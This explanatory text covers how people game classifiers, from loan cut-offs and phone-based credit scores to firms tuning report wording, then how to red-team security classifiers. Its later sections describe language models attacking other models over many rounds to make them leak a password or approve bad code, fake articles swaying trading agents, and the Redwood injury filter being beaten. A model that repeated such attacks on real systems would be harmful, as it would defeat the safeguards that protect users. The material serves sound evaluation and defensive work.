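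If the lender publishes a cut-off of 60, the 250 applicants with true scores from 50 to 59 pay to raise their scores to 60. The lender makes 750 loans, and a third of them fail. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 70, only applicants with true scores of at least 60 can reach it, so the lender accepts all 500 good borrowers and nobody else. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, in which the true cut-off is 50 and publishing 52 restores perfect accuracy.

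Good borrowers pay for this accuracy, because the 250 with true scores from 60 to 69 now have to buy 1 to 10 points each, for a total of $26,125, or about $105 per person. Bad borrowers spent the same total at the lower cut-off. The spending doesn't make anyone more likely to repay in either case.

Borrowers who cannot or will not raise their scores do worse still. Suppose half the applicants at every score don't know how to raise their scores or think it dishonest. With a cut-off of 60, the lender then accepts 125 bad borrowers, and with a cut-off of 70, it rejects 125 good ones. Anywhere in between, it still makes 125 mistakes, and only the mix of the two kinds changes. If a default costs five times as much as a wrongful refusal, as in the German credit data, the lender would choose 70, and all the good borrowers it turned away would be people who had not gamed the score.

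The lender also has to know how much gaming costs. If all the applicants can actually buy 15 points, a cut-off of 70 lets in 125 bad borrowers, and if they can buy only 5, it turns away 125 good ones. Rough estimates of the cost may still help. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were quite inaccurate and there was little gaming. They also prove that for some kinds of costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently on large problems.

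### Better borrowers or better scores

In this example, applicants raise their scores without becoming more reliable borrowers. Suppose instead that they raise their scores by paying off card debt, and that this makes them as reliable as anyone else with the new score. With a cut-off of 60, the 250 people who started between 50 and 59 become good borrowers, and all 750 loans succeed. A cut-off of 70 defeats gaming, but those 250 people cannot reach it, so they have no incentive to improve their scores and the lender loses 250 good loans.

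The lender cannot tell from scores alone whether applicants have become more likely to repay or have only changed the feature it measures, because their scores rise to the cut-off of 60 in both cases. It has to wait for repayments, then compare borrowers who reached 60 after it published the rule with borrowers who were already there. If the first group defaults much more often, the feature was easier to change than the behaviour it stood for.

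Many features reflect both real improvement and gaming. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that an exam can lead students to learn something useful, but they may also learn tricks that help only in the exam. Gaming can even be informative. If reliable borrowers can raise their score on a feature more easily than unreliable ones, a raised score is a good sign, and the lender may want to give that feature more weight.

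### Secrecy and retraining

Lenders commonly respond to gaming by keeping the rule secret and retraining it from time to time. Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust solution, because a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer it from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses applicants who never see the rule and must estimate it from data. Björkegren and colleagues cite a case from Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility formula for a welfare programme. The resulting manipulation was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget, and there were anecdotes of families hiding assets and even borrowing children.

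Retraining can fail too. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of their paper, Björkegren and colleagues simulate a population in which the most predictive feature is also the easiest to fake. An ordinary rule has a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people respond to it. Retraining on the gamed data only reduces the error in use to about 1,500. The new rule puts almost no weight on the faked feature, so people stop faking it, and it becomes predictive again in the next round's data. After 1,000 rounds, the rule still alternates between relying on the feature and giving it almost no weight.

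A rule trained to anticipate the gaming has an error of 7.3 on the original data and 6.9 in use. A lender that compared the rules only on past data would choose the ordinary rule, which is hundreds of times worse in practice. The researchers chose these figures to show how bad gaming can get. In simulations based on real phone data, retraining nearly matched the anticipating rule after about four rounds, but its performance then began to decline.

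### A field experiment in Kenya

The phone data came from an experiment with 1,557 people in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya use apps that record how people use their phones and turn the records into credit scores. Björkegren and colleagues built a similar app, but financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income or intelligence.

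Researchers first recorded how people used their phones without any incentive to change. Then they measured how easily people could game each behaviour by paying them to change one at a time, for example with 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours did. Some of the best predictors, such as the average charge of the phone's battery, were easy to change. In simulations, leaving out such features sometimes removed so much information that the predictions got worse.

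In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for instance, high earners. The app used an ordinary rule for some participants and a robust rule, which allowed for the measured costs, for others. Only some participants could see the rule. The ordinary rule for predicting income raised a participant's score for outgoing calls and incoming texts and lowered it for outgoing texts. The robust rule dropped incoming texts and cut the penalty on outgoing texts by almost three quarters, but added a penalty for evening texts.

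The table shows the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received given their true characteristics, across all the targets.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| On behaviour before any rewards | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the ordinary rule's error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule at the time of disclosure limited the increase to 9.3%. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was not statistically significant.

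Keeping the rule secret worked fairly well here. When participants could not see it, most of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction. But each challenge lasted only about a week, and real borrowers can take longer. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent several months studying an African lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

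The experiment is better evidence that people game a disclosed rule than of how much their gaming would cost a lender. The phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, so there was little accuracy to lose. The researchers' model also predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rule, but the actual error was $4.64, so people gamed the rule less effectively than predicted.

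### Companies that write for machines

Listed companies have a similar reason to adapt, because investors use programs to read their reports. Machines accounted for 39% of downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports in 2003 and 78% in 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*.

In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied whether companies changed their wording because machines were reading their reports. Programs that judge a report's tone often count its negative words. For years they relied on a general-purpose list from Harvard, which treats words like "liability" as negative even though they are routine in finance. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list made for financial writing, which became the leading one. If companies were writing for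 machines, those with the most machine readers should have started to avoid words on the new list after 2011, but not words on the old one.

After 2011, companies with more machine readers used fewer words from the new list. Cao and colleagues estimated machine readership by counting past downloads by web crawlers and by internet addresses that fetched more than 50 companies' reports in a day. A company one standard deviation higher on this measure used 9 to 11 fewer words from the new list in every 10,000, about 5% of the average. The words that became rarer included "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined". Use of words from the Harvard list did not fall. Before 2011, companies with many and few machine readers had followed similar trends.

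Cao and colleagues tested whether companies with many machine readers simply had less bad news to report as the financial crisis receded. The result held after they allowed for forced changes of chief executive, restated accounts and restructurings. They found the same pattern after 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that judges whole sentences. Companies whose investors had more AI capability then cut back on sentences that BERT classed as negative. The effect is modest, and choosing a milder word is not fraud, but an investor's tone scores now partly reflect how well a company knows the scoring method.

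Numbers may be harder to manipulate than tone. In *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Cao, Liang and Moon argue that machine readers could even reduce managers' discretion over financial statements, because the statements are easier to verify.

### Altered accounts, applications and news

Tests with deliberately altered inputs suggest that verification matters more than the choice of model. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025) studies companies that want to impress investors without triggering a fraud detector. Two accountants and a lawyer helped keep the scenario realistic. The altered reports inflated earnings by more than 100% while lowering the score on a widely used fraud test by 15%. A company would still have to get such figures past its auditors, who can ask for invoices and bank statements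 that the fraud test doesn't use.

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used records from the online lender Lending Club and altered only what applicants can change themselves. They tested three kinds of model against four kinds of alteration. Training a model on altered applications made it much more resistant to the same kind of alteration, but did not always protect it against other kinds. A lender that tests its model against only one kind of alteration may therefore overestimate the model's safety.

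*Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes an attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against every classifier tested on credit card approval data, including the most advanced. But the attacker has to learn from the model's decisions, which requires repeated access that an ordinary applicant would not have.

People with no access to an investor's systems can still attack the language models it uses to read the news. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) finds that a single fake article changes the forecasts of systems built on language models. *AutoRedTrader* (2026), which tests trading agents by feeding them misinformation, cites evidence that such agents are highly sensitive to small changes in wording. A changed forecast does not always lead to a bad trade, but a fake story about interest rates could distort the forecasts for every stock in a portfolio at once. Funds that use the same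 model could also all make the same mistake on the same day.

### One try or many

How much gaming a screen can withstand depends on who is doing it. A loan applicant usually has one try, pays for any change and may face penalties for lying. Suppose raising the score in the loan example requires a false statement, which has a 10% chance of being caught and carries a $1,500 penalty. The expected penalty of $150 leaves the applicant only $50 to spend on raising the score, enough for two points. The lender can then keep bad borrowers out with a cut-off of 62 instead of 70, although good borrowers with scores of 60 and 61 would have to lie to get a loan.

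A fraud ring has much more to gain because it does not intend to repay. If the loan is for $2,000, the ring can afford 105 points at $19 each, which is more than the whole scale, so no cut-off will keep it out. Penalties deter it less if it hides behind invented identities. It can also apply repeatedly, and if each application has an independent 5% chance of success, 30 applications have a 79% chance of producing at least one loan. The lender has to make the features harder to fake, for example by getting income figures from employers rather than applicants.

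Companies fall in between. They report every quarter, so they have many chances to learn what works, but they report under their own names and shareholders can sue them. Cao and colleagues found that after 2011, companies at high risk of lawsuits cut negative words less, while those that needed to raise a lot of money cut them more. This matches the strategic model's prediction that people game a screen more when they gain more and risk less by doing so.

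### Signs that a screen is being gamed

A cluster of scores just above the cut-off is one warning sign. In the loan example, 25 people have a true score of 60. After the lender publishes that cut-off, 275 people submit a score of 60 and nobody submits one from 50 to 59. Only 25 of the 275, or 9%, will repay. If the lender instead publishes a cut-off of 70, 275 people submit a score of 70, but all of them will repay. A cluster therefore shows that applicants know the rule, but the lender has to check repayments or documents to find out whether it is losing money.

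Another sign is that a feature predicts less well after it becomes public. Cao and colleagues found that the tone of company reports, measured with the 2011 word list, predicted stock returns less well after the list was published. They caution that this often happens to published signals because other investors start trading on them. A lender can make a cleaner comparison by keeping some features undisclosed, because population drift would probably weaken both groups of features, while gaming should mostly affect the ones applicants know about.

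A third sign is that recent loans default more often than earlier loans did at the same age. Suppose 2% of the loans made in January defaulted within three months, compared with 6% of those made in June. A recession could explain the difference, but it would also raise defaults on older loans during the same months. If the older loans are still performing normally, the lender has probably begun to accept a different kind of borrower. Many missed first payments would suggest fraud, because people who only overstated their income usually try to repay for a while.

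## Testing a security classifier against attackers

A lender can find out whether applicants are gaming its screen by waiting to see who repays. The operator of a security classifier may never hear about the attacks that got through, or may hear too late, so it is better to find the failures before attackers do. Operators usually do this by red-teaming, which means paying or inviting people to attack a system in order to find its failures. A good test has four steps:

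1. Write the threat model, including what counts as a successful attack.
2. Fix the false-positive rate at a level that ordinary users can tolerate, and keep the threshold there for the whole test.
3. Let the attackers see how the classifier responds and change their approach.
4. Report the attack success rate (the share of attacks that get through) for each number of attempts, along with the time or money it took to find a failure.

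Running the classifier on a large random sample is simpler and cheaper, but it can't replace these steps.

### What a clean random test can show

Suppose a tester tries n randomly drawn inputs and the classifier gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is p and the inputs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the tester can be 95% confident that

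p < 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and credit it to Hanley. After 50 operations of one kind without a disaster, a surgeon can rule out only a risk above about 6%.

After 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.003%, or about one failure in 33,000 inputs. A service that receives 10 million similar inputs a day could still have 300 failures a day.

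A random sample is even less informative for a security classifier. In the earlier chatbot example, one request in 100,000 was an attack, so a random sample of 100,000 requests would contain one attack on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. The tester would learn a lot about false positives but almost nothing about misses. To show that the classifier misses less than 0.003% of attacks, the tester would need a sample of 100,000 attacks, and the classifier would have to catch them all.

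Lower failure rates soon become impractical to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods would require excessive amounts of testing for software on which lives depend. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

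*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small test to forecast unwanted behaviour in a larger deployment. Its method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends the line to the rarer queries that the deployment would receive. According to the paper, the test set might be too small to capture the extreme cases. Like the 3/n rule, the forecast applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and attackers don't choose theirs at random.

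### Stating what the attacker can do

Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, ask designers to state their assumptions, how they will measure performance, and what the attacker knows, wants and can do. They call a system secure only if it meets the stated measure against every attacker the attacker model allows.

In one of their examples, an operator has a detector that flags 75% of intrusions and 50% of harmless activity. The attacker can't change what the detector sees but can choose how often to attack. An operator who trusts every verdict is wrong 25% of the time if everything is an attack and 50% of the time if nothing is. An operator who never investigates is wrong exactly as often as attacks occur, which could be always. The best policy is to follow the detector four times out of five, at random, and otherwise assume that nothing is wrong. If p is the share of cases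 that are attacks, the error rate is then

0.8 × (0.5 − 0.25p) + 0.2 × p = 0.4

Because p cancels out, the operator can promise an error rate of 40% without predicting how often the attacker will strike. The operator could not make that promise using an average measured on past activity.

Cárdenas and Baras distinguish attackers who want to cause as many errors as possible, including false alarms, from those who only want to avoid detection. The attacker's aim determines what to measure, because a test that counts only missed attacks would not reveal an attempt to wear out security staff with false alarms.

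For a chatbot safeguard, the threat model should also cover whether people can open new accounts after a ban and whether they see the classifier's score or only a refusal. These details affect how many attempts an attacker gets and how much they learn from each one.

### Keeping the threshold fixed

A tester can make almost any classifier look robust by lowering its threshold. In the bell-curve example, an attacker who lowers scores by 1 gets 15.9% of attacks past a threshold of 0. Lowering the threshold to −1 cuts this to 2.3%, but raises the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 15.9%. The classifier is no better at telling attacks from harmless cases. Attack success rates are therefore comparable only at the same false-positive rate.

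The rate of wrongful refusals also depends on the mix of harmless requests. A weapons safeguard might wrongly refuse 0.1% of all harmless requests but 20% of ordinary chemistry questions. An operator who cares about chemistry students needs a separate limit for those questions, set before the attacks begin.

### One attempt and five hundred

If each attempt has a chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

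1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 500 times has a 99% chance. A 1% success rate could therefore describe a strong defence or a nearly useless one, depending on how many attempts the attacker can make.

Real attempts are rarely independent, partly because some harmful requests are much easier to get past a classifier than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) shows that the formula holds when every attempt uses a new, randomly drawn request, but that repeated attempts at the same request follow a different law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts for any one request,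 but the average over many requests can shrink much more slowly, because the hardest requests are still blocked after the easy ones have got through.

The table shows the chance of at least one success under three assumptions, all with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. In the middle column, the chance per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, so the average chance of at least one success in N attempts is N/(N + 99).

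| Attempts on one request | 1% for every request | Varies around 1% | 2% for half the requests, zero for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 83% | 50% |

Testers could not distinguish these three cases by making only one attempt per request. They have to make repeated attempts and report the results at each stage, because extrapolating from the first attempt can be badly wrong.

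Differences between requests make the simple formula overestimate the risk to the defender. Attackers' learning from their failures has the opposite effect, because their later attempts are better than their first.

### A benchmark with attackers that learn

Testing a defence only with attacks that predate it can make a weak defence look strong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original tests, attacks on most of these defences had almost never succeeded.

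*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) measures how attackers' success grows as they learn. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model does a task such as reviewing code or assessing a vendor, while another language model tries to make it break a specific rule. The defenders are general-purpose models, not dedicated security classifiers, but many of the tasks end in a verdict such as "approved" or "rejected". The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers its earlier attempts and the defender's responses, but the defender remembers nothing from earlier rounds, as if the attacker had opened a new conversation each time.

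The main tests, in April 2026, used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors. Each model attacked and defended in every pairing, five times per scenario, for 945 contests in all. The table shows the share of contests that the attackers won within a given number of rounds.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All |
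|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Jain and colleagues' abstract on the conference website gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% for Claude to 19.0% for the weakest defender. By either set of figures, a single-round test would have missed nearly all the failures. The attackers' success rate was still rising when the contests ended, so 15 rounds do not show the most these attackers could achieve.

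The table shows both departures from independence. If attackers had kept their first-round success rate of 0.3%, they would have won about 5% of contests within 15 rounds, less than half the actual share. In rounds 2 and 3 they won about 1.7% of the remaining contests per round, five times the first-round rate, which suggests that they learned quickly. By rounds 11 to 15 the rate had fallen to about 0.5%, probably because the remaining contests were harder to win.

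A separate experiment directly tested whether attackers learn from their earlier attempts. On three scenarios, attackers who could see those attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who could not see them won none, although both had 15 attempts. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired. By the 3/n rule, attackers who cannot see their earlier attempts might still win up to about 8% of such contests. Even so, the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

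### Averages over scenarios

An attacker who can choose the task will choose the one where the defender is weakest. Claude had the lowest average failure rate in the benchmark, but it failed in 9 of 15 contests (60%) when a coding assistant had to protect a previous user's password. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each failed in one of 15. With so few contests, Claude's true failure rate in this scenario could have been from 36% to 80%. Jain and colleagues therefore ran the scenario again with 60 new contests per defender, and Claude failed in 50%, GPT-5.4 in 10% and Gemini in 5%.

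Gemini had the opposite weakness. When deciding whether a conference should accept a paper, it failed in 43% of the repeated contests, compared with 2% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. A larger measurement in July, with Claude as the only attacker, showed the same pattern. The defending Claude failed to protect the password in 63% of contests, and Gemini wrongly accepted the paper in 78%.

Ranking the models by their worst scenario in the original 945 contests would change the order. GPT-5.4 failed 13 of 15 contests in a scenario about drafting replies to support tickets, while the other two models each failed 9 of 15 in their worst scenarios. The highest failure rate among 21 scenarios with only 15 contests each tends to be an overestimate, just as an investment screen's top picks tend to be overrated, so a tester should repeat the worst scenario before relying on the result. The tester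 should also consider how much harm the failure does. In the support-ticket scenario, the defender lost if a forbidden referral code appeared in any reply, even one addressed to the attacker.

The definition of a failure can change the results considerably. Jain and colleagues normally checked particular parts of the defender's answer. When they instead searched the whole answer for forbidden text, the number of successful attacks rose from 108 to 152. In one scenario about confidential vendor assessments, it rose from 0 to 24 of 45. Some of these answers only repeated text that the attacker had supplied, so the broader count may include harmless cases, but the narrower one missed real disclosures. The tester should define failure in the threat model before seeing the results.

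### The choice of attacker and defender

The same defender can look much stronger against a weaker attacker. As attackers, Claude won 16.8% of its contests, Gemini won 12.1% and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. A developer who tested Claude's defences only with GPT-5.4 would have found an attack success rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.3% when Claude attacked. The three attackers together found between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best of them alone, but they also had three times as many contests.

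Language models also refuse to try some attacks that people can pursue, so Jain and colleagues see their benchmark as a complement to human red-teaming. A low success rate for automated attackers is weak evidence of safety against skilled human attackers.

In three scenarios, Claude as the attacker won 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each round, but 31% when the defender remembered earlier rounds. An operator can expect the lower rate only if attackers can't erase that memory by starting a new conversation or opening another account.

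An open competition that used the same benchmark shows why testers also need to measure ordinary performance. Teams built defences around one fixed model, gpt-oss-20b. Two of the defences let through 16% and 18% of attacks, but one gave satisfactory answers to 99% of ordinary questions on the first try and the other to only 71%. Across all the teams, security and usefulness were almost uncorrelated. The comparison is rough because the ordinary questions came from different scenarios and may have been put to earlier versions of the defences.

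### Failures that work again

A failure that an attacker can reuse is more dangerous than its share of the tests suggests. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks three times each against every model, without letting the attacker adapt. The attacks succeeded again in 67% of trials against the model that had originally failed. An attacker who finds a failure can therefore expect to use it repeatedly, and so can anyone they share it with.

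In the earlier chatbot example, recall fell from 99% to zero once every attacker had switched to a single attack that the classifier missed every time. A tester should therefore replay each successful attack and report how often it works again.

Attacks carried over to other models much less often, in 12% of trials on average, but the rate varied widely between models. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 72% of trials, while the reverse happened in only 5%. An operator who puts two models in series can't assume that an attack that works on one will fail against the other.

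### Redwood Research's injury filter

The other half of the fourth step is to report how long it takes to find a failure. For example, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured both their injury filter's failure rate on ordinary data and the time people needed to defeat it.

A language model received three sentences of a story from a large fan fiction archive and wrote the next one. The filter had to block any continuation that introduced a new injury, or revealed that an existing one was worse than it had seemed. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. For training, contractors labelled 166,210 passages, of which about 10% contained injuries. For the main test they labelled 100,033 more without selecting for injuries, and 2.4% of these contained one.

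Ziegler and colleagues then collected examples that fooled the classifier. Contractors wrote 1,492 by hand and 4,904 with an editing tool, and another language model produced 12,514 paraphrases of the handwritten ones. The researchers trained one classifier on the original data alone and three more with a further set of these examples added each time. They kept the total amount of training data the same, so any improvement would come from the kind of example and not the number.

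The final classifier used a very low threshold, blocking every continuation that it scored above 0.18%. If its scores were calibrated, this would amount to treating a missed injury as about 555 times as bad as a false alarm. It blocked 24.5% of harmless continuations, which would be intolerable in a chatbot, but here the system could generate another sentence. When people compared filtered and unfiltered stories, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected if filtering did not reduce quality.

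On ordinary stories, even the first classifier, which had no training on attacks, missed only two of the 2,447 injuries in the test. It reduced the share of outputs containing an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%. The final classifier's estimated rate was 0.002%, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.006%. The researchers warn that the true uncertainty is probably greater, because so few failures appeared. Confirming a difference between 0.003% and 0.002% at two standard errors would take about two million labelled passages for each classifier. Most of the reliability came from the strict threshold, so it might not carry over to tasks where false alarms do more harm.

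People trying to defeat the filter found failures quickly. Contractors started with a passage that contained an injury and edited it until the classifier accepted it at the same strict threshold the filter used. Other contractors checked that the passage still contained an injury. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without saying which one. The table shows the average time per success.

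| | First classifier | Classifier trained on all the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the editing tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The by-hand figures come from a smaller experiment, and the 44 minutes could be anything from 31 to 67. Training on attacks roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure. The team estimated that finding a failure of the first classifier by random sampling would have meant labelling about 30,000 passages, at a cost of around $10,000. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes and about $8. The 0.003% figure described ordinary use well, but it gave little indication of how long the filter would hold out against someone trying to beat it.

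Some of the successful attacks were borderline. Labellers disagreed on 10% of the adversarial passages, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. In a small blind comparison, a researcher judged that the injuries missed by the more heavily trained classifiers were somewhat less blatant. Contractors who only needed to get a passage accepted had little reason to look for blatant failures, so their results don't show how hard those were to find.

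The team later said that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive. It had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and it concluded that it had fallen well short. Random sampling still turned up failures, and training on attacks had neither reduced their rate nor eliminated the blatant ones. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced an unmistakably violent passage that the classifier scored at 0.10%.

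The team also doubted how much the doubled attack times meant. The classifier was small and had learned little from the adversarial examples. With a threshold of 50%, it would have accepted more than 99% of the tool-written passages held back for checking, most of which contained injuries. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier becoming more likely to reject passages in the style of the contractors' attacks, without getting better at detecting injuries. If so, attackers with a different style might have needed much less than 26 minutes. The team did not consider the project proof that the approach fails, because better training choices might have produced better results.

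### Turning robustness into a cost

No attacker has unlimited time and money, so it would be unreasonable to reject every classifier that could be defeated with unlimited resources. But some attackers certainly have a few hundred dollars and a free weekend. By stating a budget, a tester can ask how much time and money it takes to defeat a classifier, rather than whether the classifier is robust.

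Suppose an attacker has $500, and each attempt costs $5 and has an independent 1% chance of success. The attacker can afford 100 attempts and has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the operator requires a verified account that raises the cost to $50 per attempt, the attacker can afford only 10 attempts, and the chance falls to just under 10%, even though the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed. The reduction lasts only if the operator can keep the cost high, because an attacker who finds a cheap source of verified accounts can make 100 attempts again.

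Attackers who want money need to earn more from a failure than they spend finding and exploiting it. Suppose a thief spends $2,000 to find a way past an account-recovery classifier, and each account then brings in $200 but costs $20 to rob. The thief makes a profit after 12 accounts, but loses $200 if the operator notices the thefts and fixes the classifier after 10. If finding the failure cost twice as much, the thief would need to rob 23 accounts to make a profit. Faster detection can therefore partly make up for a weaker classifier, and a stronger classifier for slower detection, unless a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

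A test in which nobody finds a failure also gives a lower bound on the average time needed to find one. If failures turn up at a constant rate, the 3/n rule applies to hours as well as inputs. After 600 hours of attacks without a success, the tester can be 95% confident that finding a failure takes more than 200 hours on average. This holds only for attackers with the same skill, tools and access as those in the test, and the rate may rise as they learn.

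An operator who expects attackers to cooperate should compare the test result with their combined time. If a failure takes an average of 200 hours to find, one person who tries for three hours has only about a 1.5% chance of success. But 1,000 people who try for three hours each will find about 15 failures between them, and one may be enough if they share it.

The effort needed to defeat a classifier also depends on the attackers' tools. Redwood's training on attacks doubled the time contractors needed, but the editing tool offset most of that gain. Defeating the original classifier by hand took 20 minutes, and defeating the hardened one with the tool took 26. Automated attackers can reduce the human effort further. The 945 contests in Jain and colleagues' benchmark took about 104 hours of running time and an estimated 110 million tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly one hour and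 one million tokens per successful attack. No person wrote any of the attempts. The operator should date these measurements and repeat them when better attackers become available.

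## Making classifiers harder to fool and what it costs

The obvious way to fix the failures red-teamers find is to train the classifier on them. Adversarial training does this systematically, using inputs made to fool the classifier. Redwood's contractors wrote and edited such inputs by hand, but for images, a program can make millions of them during training.

### Adversarial training

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the goal as a minimum over models of a maximum over permitted changes:

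min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the model, x is the input, y is its true class and Δ is the set of permitted changes. L is the loss, which is larger the worse the model's answer. Ordinary training minimises the same expression without the inner maximum. Including the maximum means the model has to do well on the most damaging version of each example.

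Training alternates between attacking the model and correcting it:

1. Take a batch of training examples and give each one a small random change within the limits.
2. Calculate how the loss would respond to a change in each part of the input, and move every part a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any part that has gone past its limit back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times.
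5. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the altered examples, keeping their original labels.
6. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used this method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Colour values in these images run from 0 to 255, and the attack could change each by up to 8, in steps of 2. The researchers estimated that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

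The search in steps 2 to 4 finds a damaging change but not necessarily the worst one, so the model learns to resist only the kind of attack it trains on. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that protecting credit-scoring models against one kind of alteration did not always protect them against others. Training against a stronger attack may not help much. In one experiment in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), it raised accuracy under attack only from 50.72% to 50.91% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.09% to 77.57%.

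### Natural error plus boundary error

Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts:

R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f)

R_bdy is the boundary error from the first section. The equation holds for every classifier and every distribution, because an input misclassified under attack was either misclassified already or classified correctly but too close to the boundary. In the bell-curve example with a shift of 1, the robust error of 15.9% consists of 2.3% natural error and 13.6% boundary error.

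Reducing one part of the error sometimes increases the other, although this identity does not prove that it must. In the first section's example of alternating strips, the perfect classifier has no natural error but a boundary error of 100%, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that ignores the input and calls everything positive has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

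Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES, which minimises

E [ φ(f(X)·Y) + max over X′ in B(X, ε) of φ(f(X)·f(X′)/λ) ]

The function φ is a smooth substitute for counting mistakes. The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises disagreement between an input's score and that of the nearby input whose score disagrees with it most. The developer chooses λ. In the strip example, a very large λ leads to the perfect classifier, and a very small λ leads to the classifier that labels every input positive.

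### One sturdy feature and 10,000 fragile ones

Tsipras and colleagues show why accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited data. In their example, each input belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. One sturdy feature equals the true class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of many fragile features equals the true class multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

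If a classifier has 10,000 fragile features with η = 0.03, each alone points to the right class only 51.2% of the time. Their average, however, has noise of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the right side of zero. A classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time. A fund can make money in the same way, by combining many bets that are barely better than even.

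An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the average for a positive case from +0.03 to −0.03, which cuts the classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%. The same shift can't flip the sturdy feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

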